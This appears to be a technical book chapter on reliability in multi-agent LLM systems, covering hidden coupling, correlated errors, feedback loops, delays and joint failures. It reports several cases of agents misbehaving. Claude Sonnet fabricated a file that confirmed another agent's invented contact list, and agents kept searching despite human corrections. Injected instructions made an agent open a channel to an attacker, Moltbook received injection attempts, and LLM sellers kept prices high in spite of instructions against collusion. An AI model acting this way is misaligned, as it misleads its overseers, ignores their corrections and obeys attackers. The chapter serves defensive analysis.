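Engineers can deliberately damage messages in a running system to see how it responds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 29,000 runs of such tests. With faulty messages, teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat teams did better because the evidence could reach its destination by another path. Of the failures, 21% gave no immediate sign of a problem.

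### Influence that the graph leaves out

Nobody can break a link that is not in the drawing, yet agents can also affect each other through things they share.

Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in the shared file system, without pointing out that no list existed. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. A graph of the messages between agents would have missed much of this influence, because the false belief also spread through the file.

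A shared budget can have a similar effect without carrying any information. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents that draw on one daily pool of credits for an online service. Each uses as many as its work requires, the pool runs out, and all of them have to stop. If the Buyer and the Auditor shared a pool, a busy day for the Buyer could leave the Auditor unable to check the Buyer's orders.

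Agents also affect each other by changing the world they act in. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted automatic pricing software (which did not use language models). In local markets with two or three sellers, profit margins rose by roughly 36%. The programs had no explicit way to communicate, but each could react to the others' prices.

Some links form only after the system has started. An agent may launch helpers, follow a web address that another party supplies, or connect to a new service. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which malicious instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection. An OpenClaw bot (a personal agent built on open-source software) then accepted and answered messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A graph drawn at design time could not have included that link.

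### How often different models make the same mistake

A shared language model is harder to draw as a link because it is not a channel between agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents on the same model often failed on the same tasks. They conclude that engineers cannot simply multiply the agents' separate reliabilities to get the team's reliability.

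Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

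Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither. This matters for agents that check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stood out because they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An analyst who built one agent on each model for diversity would have gained almost no diversity.

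Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since unrelated models will choose the same wrong option if it is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. But these matches still count when judging whether a vote will catch mistakes, because a tempting wrong option is itself a common cause of failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer often lost the vote.

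The pattern appears in forecasting as well as in multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Even a complete table of correlations between pairs does not determine how often all the agents in a team will fail together. Suppose three agents each fail on half of their tasks, and each pair fails together on a quarter. If there are four equally common kinds of task, all three agents could fail on the first kind and a different agent could fail alone on each of the others. Alternatively, a different pair could fail on each of three kinds, with no failures on the fourth. Both cases match the figures for single agents and pairs, but all three agents fail together on a quarter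 of the tasks in the first case and never in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measured the gap for 67 models from 21 providers. All the models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model that Chen fitted to the errors of every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key might also explain some of the excess, since they would make every model look wrong. But voting cannot choose a correct answer that none of the models gave, so the rate at which they all fail limits how accurate voting can be.

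### Correlation and influence

When two agents often make the same mistake, the first may be misleading the second, the second may be misleading the first, or both may be responding to something else. Their shared mistakes alone therefore don't justify drawing an arrow between them. The right repair depends on the cause. If the Forecaster misleads the Auditor, correcting the Forecaster will help the Auditor too. If both misread a sales figure because they run on the same model, correcting the Forecaster alone will leave the Auditor's error in place.

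Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, built a test case in which no network influenced another. They divided twelve small neural networks into three groups and trained each network separately to imitate a fixed rule for its group. The networks exchanged no messages, and no network's training depended on what the others did. Given the same inputs, members of a group still agreed 98.4% of the time, and two standard clustering methods applied to this behaviour wrongly detected three coalitions.

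Berg and colleagues then measured the statistical dependence between the internal states of each pair of networks. When all twelve networks received the same inputs, the three groups appeared again. When each received its own random inputs, which removed the common cause, the groups disappeared, and the dependence within the detected groups was only 1.01 times the dependence between them.

The internal measure cannot prove influence by itself either. In another experiment, Berg and colleagues rewarded networks for coordinating and recovered the groups they had planted. But the members of each group also received the same target as an input, and that alone could make their states depend on each other. The researchers note that their measure is observational and does not separate direct influence from common inputs.

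An analyst can find out by changing one agent and watching the other. In a test copy of the purchasing company, the analyst could replace the Forecaster's estimate with a wrong one on randomly chosen runs and keep the Auditor's other inputs the same. If the Auditor makes more mistakes on those runs, the Forecaster's message affects the Auditor. The test needs many runs because language models can give different answers to the same input. Yu and colleagues did something similar when they ran each question with and without an inserted error.

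The same approach can reveal an unrecorded channel. The analyst blocks every recorded path from one agent to another, changes what the first agent does, and checks whether the second still reacts. Shared files, budgets and services have to stay in place during the test, because separating the agents completely would also remove the hidden channel and wrongly suggest that none existed.

### Adding hidden causes to the graph

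A coupling graph can also represent shared causes. An analyst can add a point for the shared model, with arrows to the Forecaster and the Auditor, and further points for a shared file or a pool of credits. This is often the best solution. The graph then contains points that are not agents, but the same kinds of rule apply to it. However, the analyst must first know that the cause exists, which agents it affects, how often it occurs and how strongly it affects each of them.

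The last two are numbers, and reliability engineers have a simple way to include them. They split a component's failures into independent ones and ones that disable the whole group at once, as *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains. The beta factor is the share that disables the group. It is unrelated to the transmission rate β in *From Spark to Fire*. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three copies of an agent that decide by majority vote.

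Suppose the purchasing company replaces its Auditor with three Auditors that vote, and each is wrong on about 5% of orders. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on about 0.7% of orders. If a fifth of each Auditor's errors come from a cause that misleads all three, the vote will be wrong on about 1.5% of orders. If half of them do, the figure is 2.7%. Adding more Auditors can remove almost all of the independent errors, but not the 1% or 2.5% that come from the shared cause. The company may never have measured what fraction of the errors are shared. If it assumes that none are, the vote could be wrong nearly four times as often as it expects.

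Measuring the errors of pairs is not enough to determine that number for a larger team. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of simultaneous failure in a 30-component system, all with the same dependence between pairs. When that dependence was strongest, the average number of components that failed in the first incident ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model.

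An analyst may also add the wrong cause. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers, two of whom must approve an action. When faulty evidence reached all three, they approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of cases. Giving the reviewers different models lowered that rate only to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed these relationships into the simulation, so the figures do not show how real reviewers would behave. They do illustrate how a company could diversify its models and still leave its reviewers dependent on the same evidence. The purchasing company would be in this position if its three Auditors all relied on the same estimate from the Forecaster.

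Links that form at run time are harder to add. An analyst can include a point for "some outside agent", but has little basis for the numbers on its arrows without knowing who will make contact or what they will send. Limiting which contacts are possible may be more useful. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved services and treating any address that another party supplies only as text to read, never as a place to connect to.

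### When no organisation knows all the links

A company that runs every agent can at least inspect its own settings and logs. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from one where several organisations share a set of rules, and from open environments where no authority governs everyone. When agents belong to different organisations, no organisation can see how the others built theirs, and each one's logs normally stop at its own boundary. If a supplier used an agent to answer the purchasing company's Buyer, the company could draw the link between those two agents, but not the links behind the supplier's agent. It also could not tell whether that agent ran on the same model as its own Auditor, unless an agreement required the supplier to disclose this.

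A company may not know that it has joined a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers can start receiving messages from customers' agents. The company's diagram of its system would still show a person at the other end.

They also describe attacks that cross several organisations. A risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading its posts. An agent that followed such instructions could pass them on to agents at other companies. Each company might then see only a small oddity, such as an unexpected call to an online service, and no single company could inspect all the systems that connected these events.

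Organisations that share rules can recover part of the missing graph. Reid and colleagues suggest that these organisations limit agents to monitored channels, label data with its origin as it moves between agents, pool their monitoring data and test their agents together. No authority can require these measures in an open environment, so the recovered graph will cover only the organisations that choose to take part.

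## Feedback loops, gain and delay

The ordering spiral arose because the purchasing company's log contained orders but no sales. Suppose the Forecaster predicts 95% of last week's logged orders and the Buyer adds a 10% reserve. Neither step looks dangerous, since the forecast is slightly cautious and the reserve protects against shortages, but each pass through the loop multiplies orders by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. This factor is the loop's gain, and a disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

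If customers buy 1,000 units every week and the company starts by ordering the same number, it will order about 3,140 units in week 26. By then the warehouse will hold about 23,700 units, almost 24 weeks of sales.

With a reserve of 5%, the gain is 0.9975, and orders fall by about 6% over the same 26 weeks. The gain reaches 1 at a reserve of about 5.3%. Nobody could find this threshold by inspecting the Buyer alone, because it also depends on the Forecaster's 95%. Orders would still be wrong with a gain below 1. They would slowly approach zero while customers kept buying, because no information about sales enters the loop.

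If the Recorder logged sales instead of orders, the loop would be open. The company would order 1,045 units every week and have only 1,170 units left over after 26 weeks. If the Forecaster averaged last week's orders and sales before taking 95%, the gain would be about 0.52, and orders would settle about 9% above sales.

A coupling graph can represent all this if its numbers are multipliers for the size of an order. Probabilities of error would not work, because the forecast is wrong from the first week on, so its probability of being wrong can't rise any further even though the error keeps growing.

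### Two booksellers on Amazon

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes a real loop of this kind. In 2011 a member of his biology lab looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed two new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91.

The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used programs that reacted to each other's prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed the higher price because it would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order.

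A full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684. The reported prices fit this gain. Bordeebook's price must have been about $2.198 million on the first day, and ten rounds raise that to within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates Eisen's observations to 8–18 April, which leaves ten days for the ten rounds.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If the spiral started from prices like these, it had been running for about six weeks when Eisen's lab noticed it. Each multiplier made sense for the seller who chose it, but prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. A price cap in either program would have stopped the growth.

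Sellers that adapt their strategies can also settle at a high price instead of raising it forever. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that language-model sellers in simulated markets could come to keep prices high without any explicit way to coordinate. Instructions that warned the agents against collusion often failed to prevent this. As with the German petrol stations, the feedback loop runs through the prices that sellers observe.

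### When a team amplifies an error

In a larger team, an error can return to an agent by many routes, so multiplying the numbers round a single loop is not enough. Xie and colleagues derive a condition for growth from their rule, in which β is the chance that a sender passes on a false claim and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. While the claim is rare, almost every agent can still adopt it, and two senders seldom push it at the same time. The noisy-OR is then almost the same as a sum:

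sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t)

The sum is over the agents that send messages to agent i. How fast the claim spreads depends on the graph's spectral radius, ρ. One way to find ρ is to assign every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of its senders' numbers. In the long run, ρ is the average factor by which the numbers grow per repetition. If every agent has the same number of senders, ρ equals that number.

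The claim's growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ, which is above 1 when βρ is greater than δ. The next table gives the growth factors for β = 0.4 and δ = 0.5.

| Graph | Spectral radius | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.5 |
| One-way ring of three agents | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hub linked both ways to four others | 2 | 1.3 |
| Five agents, all linked to each other | 4 | 2.1 |

With the same β and δ, a rare error fades in the ring but more than doubles each round in the fully linked team. The doubling doesn't last, because fewer agents remain to adopt the error. Under the full rule, each of the five agents would settle at a probability of about 0.56. Below the threshold, the error also fades under the full rule, because the sum is never lower than the risk.

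The chain is a more serious problem for the threshold. The first agent has no senders, so its number becomes 0 at the first repetition. The second agent's number becomes 0 at the next, and so on until every number is 0. The same happens in every graph without cycles, so the spectral radius of any such graph is 0. An analyst who relied on the threshold would conclude that an error can't grow in a chain, however large β is.

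Yet an error can easily reach the end of a chain. In the codeword test, 92% of the agents in the one-way chain ended up with the codeword. With the fitted β of 0.92, the codeword has a 72% chance of passing all four links at the first attempt. Xie and colleagues don't comment on the conflict. They check the threshold only in a star and a fully linked team, and they describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

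The drawing and the rule are both adequate here, because applying the rule round by round shows the error moving down the chain. The shortcut fails because the spectral radius only indicates whether an error will keep multiplying as it circulates. An analyst needs a separate calculation for how far the error will travel on its first pass.

Even in graphs with loops, the threshold may not distinguish dangerous teams from safe ones. Such graphs have a spectral radius of at least 1, and recovery (δ) was at most 0.025 in the codeword test, so any β above 0.025 would put them over the threshold.

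Xie and colleagues also fitted the rule to teams with a filter that checks claims before they reach the next agent. In a star-shaped LangGraph team, the strictest filter reduced β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of agents holding the false claim from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to 0, so the team's growth factor was about 1.07, still above the threshold of 1. At that rate, an error takes about ten rounds to double. In a short task, the speed of growth can matter more than whether the factor is above 1.

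### Corrections that arrive late

In the loops so far, the agents reinforce a disturbance. Companies also build loops to correct errors, and those can fail because of delay. Suppose the Buyer tries to keep a fixed amount of stock and each week corrects a fraction k of the gap between the target and the stock. If its stock figure is d weeks old, the gap x changes by the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t − d)

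When the figure is current (d = 0), each correction multiplies the gap by 1 − k. If k is between 0 and 1, the gap closes smoothly. If k is between 1 and 2, the Buyer overshoots, but by less each time. If k is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

If the figure is one week old, the limit on k falls to 1. When k is 1, a new shortage of 100 units produces weekly gaps of 100, 100, 0, −100, −100 and 0, where a negative gap is a surplus. The cycle then repeats.

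For any delay, the limit is the value of k at which the swings continue forever at the same size. Substituting a wave of constant size into the rule gives a cycle of 4d + 2 weeks for a delay of d weeks, and a limit of k = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The limit is about 0.62 for a delay of two weeks and 0.45 for three.

A Buyer with k = 0.8 is therefore within the limit for a one-week delay but over the limit for a two-week delay. The next table shows how a shortage of 100 units that appears in week 0 develops.

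| Age of the stock figure | Week 0 | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One week | 100 | −28 | −38 | 2 |
| Two weeks | 100 | −140 | 215 | −320 |

The three cases have the same links and the same k, so they look identical in a graph that shows only strengths. An analyst can fix this by writing the delay on the arrow, or by adding separate points for last week's stock and the stock of the week before, much as Yu and colleagues used a separate point for each turn of a conversation. The spectral radius of the enlarged graph, with its strengths included, is 0.2 with current figures, 0.89 with a delay of one week and 1.08 with a delay of two weeks, which means that the swings grow by about 8% a week with the two-week delay.

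Delay has a milder effect on a loop that reinforces a disturbance. If the log took two weeks to reach the Forecaster instead of one, orders in the spiral would still grow by 4.5% on every trip, but each trip would take twice as long.

Late deliveries can cause the same swings as late information. Suppose the Buyer knows its current stock, but deliveries take d extra weeks. If the Buyer ignores what it has already ordered, it will keep ordering to fill the same gap, and the gap will follow the same equation. If it subtracts the goods in transit from the gap before ordering, the limit on k returns to 2, however long deliveries take.

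### Supply chains run by language models

Researchers have measured such swings among AI agents in the beer game, a simulation that business schools have used since the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much beer to order or produce. Shipments typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and players pay for surplus stock and unfilled orders. Neighbouring firms form loops, because orders travel up the chain and goods come back later. Small changes in demand tend to cause swings in orders that grow at each step towards the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

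In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, play the same 25-week supply chain game 30 times, with identical customer purchases in every run. The retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew towards the factory and, within each firm, over time. The pattern was similar when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents' own decisions must have started the swings.

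The growth of the differences over time is better evidence of feedback than their larger size near the factory. The larger size could arise without feedback if each firm exaggerated the orders it received, as in a one-way chain. An unusual order changes a firm's stock, backlog and later deliveries, which affect what it orders next.

Long and colleagues tried to steady the agents' orders by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers for each decision and using the most common one. Orders still varied substantially between runs. They conclude that the main cause was the model's ordering policy, which overreacted to backlogs and gave too little weight to goods in transit, rather than random variation between its answers.

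Training the model on simulated games worked better, lowering the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the variation in cost between runs from 26% to 13% of the average. The most expensive run cost 1,353, compared with 2,847 before. All four firms used one model, which learned from all of their results. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm to reduce that firm's own costs, the orders became only slightly steadier, and extreme orders still occurred.

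A limit on spending also helped, without any training. It prevented firms from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock, and lowered total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Costs for Qwen-3 4B were already much lower and fell by only 3%.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, examined how agents treat goods in transit. They ran each team 32 times for 20 periods, using DeepSeek and GPT models. The agents knew that demand varied randomly between zero and eight units. In teams where all four agents used the same model, order variance still rose by 74–82% along the chain. A statistical analysis of the orders showed that the agents gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not received, which is the mistake that makes a delivery delay dangerous in the equation above.

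When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger reasoning model to a single agent above the retailer, that agent's costs fell, but the swings grew and the whole chain's costs rose. Upgrading all four agents reduced the swings. So did letting the agents see each other's stock and backlogs, which lowered average order variance in the weaker DeepSeek team from 39 to 20. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) reports that its simulations reproduced the bullwhip effect, but that the benefit of sharing information could shrink or even reverse when agents were inclined to take risks.

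Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple formula that bases each order on recent demand and subtracts goods in transit. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. The game's links and delays therefore do not make large swings inevitable, and an analyst also needs to know how each agent turns its information into an order.

### Conversations that do not end

Two agents that answer every message form a loop in which each message produces one more. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange had continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash.

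The cost stayed modest because each post drew only one reply. If three agents each answered every post by the other two, each post would draw two replies, and the number of new posts would double every round.

The agents had been instructed to keep replying, so the result does not show that conversations usually go on like this. When the researcher only asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, the exchange ended after about six minutes, even though Flux had mistaken its own posts for those of a twin. An earlier incident that looked like an endless loop inspired the experiment. It alarmed the agents' owner, who shut down Flux. A user was later found to have been prompting the agents every few messages, so a graph of only the two agents would have wrongly suggested a self-sustaining loop.

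Some conversations continue but stop producing anything new. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models that answered each other often became repetitive and stayed that way, even with each answer limited to 50 tokens. Other loops become more expensive with every round. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes trapping scammers' AI systems in repetitive work. In one version, each round adds to the text the model must read in the next, so the cost per round rises until the text reaches the model's length limit.

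*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. The researchers' program draws a graph of each project, finds cycles that repeatedly call models or tools, and checks whether a firm limit applies to the whole cycle. It reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Fourteen of the confirmed loops were conversations among several agents with no limit on the number of turns. The six false alarms were real loops, but they had limits the program did not detect.

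These figures count loops that the code allows to run forever, but they don't show how often this has happened. They also leave out at least seven cases, which the researchers found when they checked loops reported by other methods.

An exit condition does not guarantee that a loop will end if the condition depends on the model's behaviour. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches, and each search made the conversation longer. The code had a break statement, but it ended only an inner loop. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request for a real one and tried again, with no limit on attempts.

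Hou and colleagues could detect these problems because their graph also records stopping limits and stored text that grows each round. A coupling graph with only agents, arrows and strengths could contain the same cycles, but it would not show which of them are certain to stop.

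## When three or more agents act jointly

In a feedback loop, an analyst can follow a disturbance from one agent to the next. However, following a single disturbance will not reveal failures that happen only when several agents go wrong at once.

Suppose the owner of the purchasing company adds two safeguards against oversized orders. The Auditor must refuse any order above 2,000 units, whatever the estimate. Each evening, a simple program reads the Recorder's log and cancels any order logged at more than 2,000 units before the supplier ships it. An oversized order can then reach the warehouse only if the Forecaster's estimate is far too high, the Auditor overlooks the limit, and the Recorder logs too small a quantity, all in the same week.

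An analyst can check this in a test copy of the company by making the agents err on purpose.

| Agents that err | What happens to this week's order | Oversized order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | It has a normal size | No |
| Forecaster | The Auditor refuses it | No |
| Auditor | It has a normal size anyway | No |
| Recorder | It has a normal size anyway | No |
| Forecaster and Auditor | The program cancels it | No |
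| Forecaster and Recorder | The Auditor refuses it | No |
| Auditor and Recorder | It has a normal size anyway | No |
| All three | Nothing stops it | Yes |

Every test with one or two errors passes. An analyst who fitted a noisy-OR to only these results would set every strength to zero and predict that oversized orders never arrive. Waiting for the failure to occur by itself wouldn't help much. If the agents made these errors independently in 5%, 2% and 3% of weeks, all three would coincide in 3 weeks out of 100,000. Even a simulation of 10,000 weeks would have only a 26% chance of including such a week.

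### Mixed differences

A mixed difference measures how much of an outcome remains after an analyst has accounted for smaller combinations of causes. Let F be 1 if the oversized order arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and list in brackets the causes that are present. For three causes A, B and C, the mixed difference is

F(A,B,C) − F(A,B) − F(A,C) − F(B,C) + F(A) + F(B) + F(C) − F(none)

Subtracting the three pairs removes everything that any two causes do together. But each cause belongs to two pairs, so this step removes its separate effect twice, and adding the single outcomes corrects for that. The last term does the same for the baseline, the outcome with no causes present. If A, B and C have only separate and pairwise effects, the result is zero. In the purchasing example it is 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the whole failure is a joint effect. (By Pérez-Reche's convention this effect has order four,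 because the affected outcome counts as well as the three causes.)

For two causes, the formula reduces to F(A,B) − F(A) − F(B) + F(none). In the Auditor's original task, comparing the order with the estimate, let F be 1 if the Auditor refuses and 0 if it approves. The Auditor refuses when exactly one of the two is inflated and approves otherwise, so the mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The negative sign means that the two causes together produce fewer refusals than the sum of their separate effects. Rommens and colleagues use the same pattern, called "exclusive or", to show that some rules can't be a sum of one contribution per input. In any such sum, the results for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the results for the two single cases, but here the totals are 0 and 2.

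The effects of single agents and pairs also depend on the analyst's starting point. If the analyst starts from a week in which all agents work properly, no single error matters, but if the analyst starts from a week in which the oversized order has arrived, correcting any one of the three agents would have prevented it. An investigator of the failure could therefore call each agent the cause, even though each had been cleared in tests that started from a healthy system. Rommens and colleagues show that the largest sets of causes that act jointly are the same from either starting point.

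### The choice of scale

When F is a probability, whether causes act jointly can depend on how the analyst measures the outcome. Suppose two senders are both wrong, and the first misleads a receiver with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The noisy-OR assumes that they act independently, so together they mislead it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Yet the mixed difference is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.3, which makes the senders seem to act jointly. The difference is negative because both senders sometimes succeed on the same occasion, and the receiver can be misled only once.

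The effect disappears when measured on the logarithm of the chance that the receiver is not misled. This logarithm is −0.92 with the first sender alone, −0.69 with the second alone, and −1.61 with both, which is the sum of the two. A third sender that misleads the receiver with probability 0.4 would produce a three-way mixed difference of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 in probabilities, but again zero in logarithms.

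The right scale depends on the purpose. Probabilities suit an owner who wants to know how many failures a repair will prevent, because losses depend on the number of failures. Logarithms are better for finding out whether the senders have separate ways of misleading the receiver. An analyst who reports a joint effect should say which scale it is on.

The oversized order is a joint effect on any scale. Seven of the eight combinations have the same outcome, so all but one of their contributions to the mixed difference cancel, leaving the difference between that outcome and the eighth. Changing the values assigned to outcomes can make this difference zero only if success and failure get the same value.

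A joint effect can also arise when no group acts as a unit. Suppose three Auditors vote, and errors by any two are enough to approve a bad order. The three-way mixed difference is 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2, although no failure requires all three to err. Rommens and colleagues found the same term in a model where any of three overlapping groups can activate an agent. The term comes from combining the groups' effects with "or", which prevents an agent from being activated more than once, rather than from any individual group.

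### When groups add pressure

Joint effects can change how something spreads through a population. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, modelled how people adopt a norm or a new product. A person can pick it up from any contact who has adopted it, as in a simple disease model. Some people also belong to groups of three, where they face extra pressure to adopt once both other members have done so. Adopters can also give up the norm or product.

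A person in such a group adopts at rate β when only one of the others has adopted and at rate 2β + β_Δ when both have, where β is the rate of adoption from one contact and β_Δ is the extra rate from the group. The mixed difference is (2β + β_Δ) − β − β + 0 = β_Δ, so the group rate is exactly the part of the influence that pairwise rates don't include.

To find out what happens in a large population, Iacopini and colleagues assumed that everyone has the average number of contacts and groups and that people's states are independent of each other. The share of adopters, ρ, then changes at the rate

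dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + λ_Δρ²(1 − ρ)

The unit of time is the average time an adopter keeps the norm. The scaled pair rate λ is β times the average number of contacts, divided by the rate at which adopters give up the norm. The scaled group rate λ_Δ is calculated the same way for groups. The first term is the loss of adopters, the second is recruitment by single contacts, and the third is recruitment by groups. The third term contains ρ² because both other members of the group must have adopted the norm.

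With a pair rate of 0.8 and a group rate of 2.5, the terms have these values, in percentage points of the population per unit of time:

| Share of adopters | Loss | Gain from single contacts | Gain from groups | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.00 | 7.20 | 2.25 | −0.55 |
| 20% | 20.00 | 12.80 | 8.00 | +0.80 |
| 40% | 40.00 | 19.20 | 24.00 | +3.20 |
| 60% | 60.00 | 19.20 | 36.00 | −4.80 |

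When adopters are rare, groups with two adopters are rarer still, and the norm dies out. Once enough people have adopted it, groups recruit faster than people leave. A norm that starts with fewer than 15.1% of people disappears, while one that starts with more settles at 52.9%, because recruitment and departures balance at those two shares.

Without groups, a norm with a pair rate of 0.8 always dies out, because each adopter recruits fewer than one replacement. Raising the pair rate to about 2.12 would reproduce the final level of 53%, but the norm in the model would then reach that level from any starting share, however small. A fixed pair rate therefore can't reproduce both the final level and the norm's extinction from a small start.

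This differs from the threshold in *From Spark to Fire*, where a rare error grows or fades depending on the transmission rate, the recovery rate and the graph. In the group model, the initial number of adopters matters too. Even if the norm died out in every test that began with a single adopter, it might still spread if a fifth of the population adopted it at once.

Iacopini and colleagues checked their formula on simulated networks of 2,000 people with a pair rate of 0.75 and a group rate of 2.5. At these rates, the formula gives a tipping point of 20% and a final level of 50%. The tipping point accurately separated the simulations that died out from those that persisted. With a group rate of 2.5, tipping points occur only when the pair rate is between about 0.66 and 1. With a group rate of 1 or less, groups can increase the final number of adopters but can't create a tipping point.

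The researchers also ran the model on records of face-to-face contacts from a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. A tipping point appeared in all four settings when the group rate was 2, but not when it was 0.8. The researchers simulated the spread over these real contacts, so the results show what would happen if people responded to groups in this way, not whether they do.

Peixoto and colleagues object to attributing the tipping point to groups. They get the same equation from an ordinary graph in which any two adopting contacts put extra pressure on a person, even if those two have never met, so the joint effect does not require a shared group. A sudden change does not prove a joint effect either, because Rommens and colleagues cite networks of oscillators that synchronize abruptly although every interaction is pairwise. If a false claim suddenly took over a team of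 AI agents, an analyst would still have to test how individual agents respond to combinations of messages.

### Turning groups into pairs

Researchers disagree about whether models with groups are necessary. Part of the dispute is over whether group models can be translated exactly into pairwise ones. In *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions*, Llabrés, Toral and colleagues (2026) studied a class of models in which agents hold one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent looks at one of its groups and switches its opinion with a probability that depends on the fraction of the other members who disagree with it. They translated this into a model in which the agent picks a single neighbour and copies its opinion. The probabilities of picking each neighbour serve as the link weights, and with the right weights, every agent has exactly the same chance of switching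 in both models.

An agent is in a group with two others, J and K. In the linear version of the rule, the agent's chance of switching equals the fraction who disagree with it. In a nonlinear version, the chance equals the square of that fraction.

| Who disagrees | Chance of switching, linear rule | Chance of switching, squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| J only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| K only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
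| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the linear rule, the agent can copy J half of the time and K the other half, whatever their opinions. Two ordinary links with fixed weights therefore reproduce the group's effect exactly. The mixed difference is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0, so the linear rule has no joint effect.

For the squared rule, the mixed difference is 1/2. When only J disagrees, the agent must copy J with probability 1/4 and K with probability 3/4. When only K disagrees, these probabilities, which are the link weights, must be reversed. The weights therefore change whenever opinions change, and calculating the weight of one link requires knowing both neighbours' opinions. Each step of the new model involves only two agents, but the joint effect remains in the weights.

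Llabrés and colleagues found that approximations could sometimes omit this bookkeeping. For the linear rule, the overall behaviour was the same as on a graph with equal weights. For nonlinear rules, an ordinary graph with a nonlinear rule reproduced the main trends when the groups were well connected.

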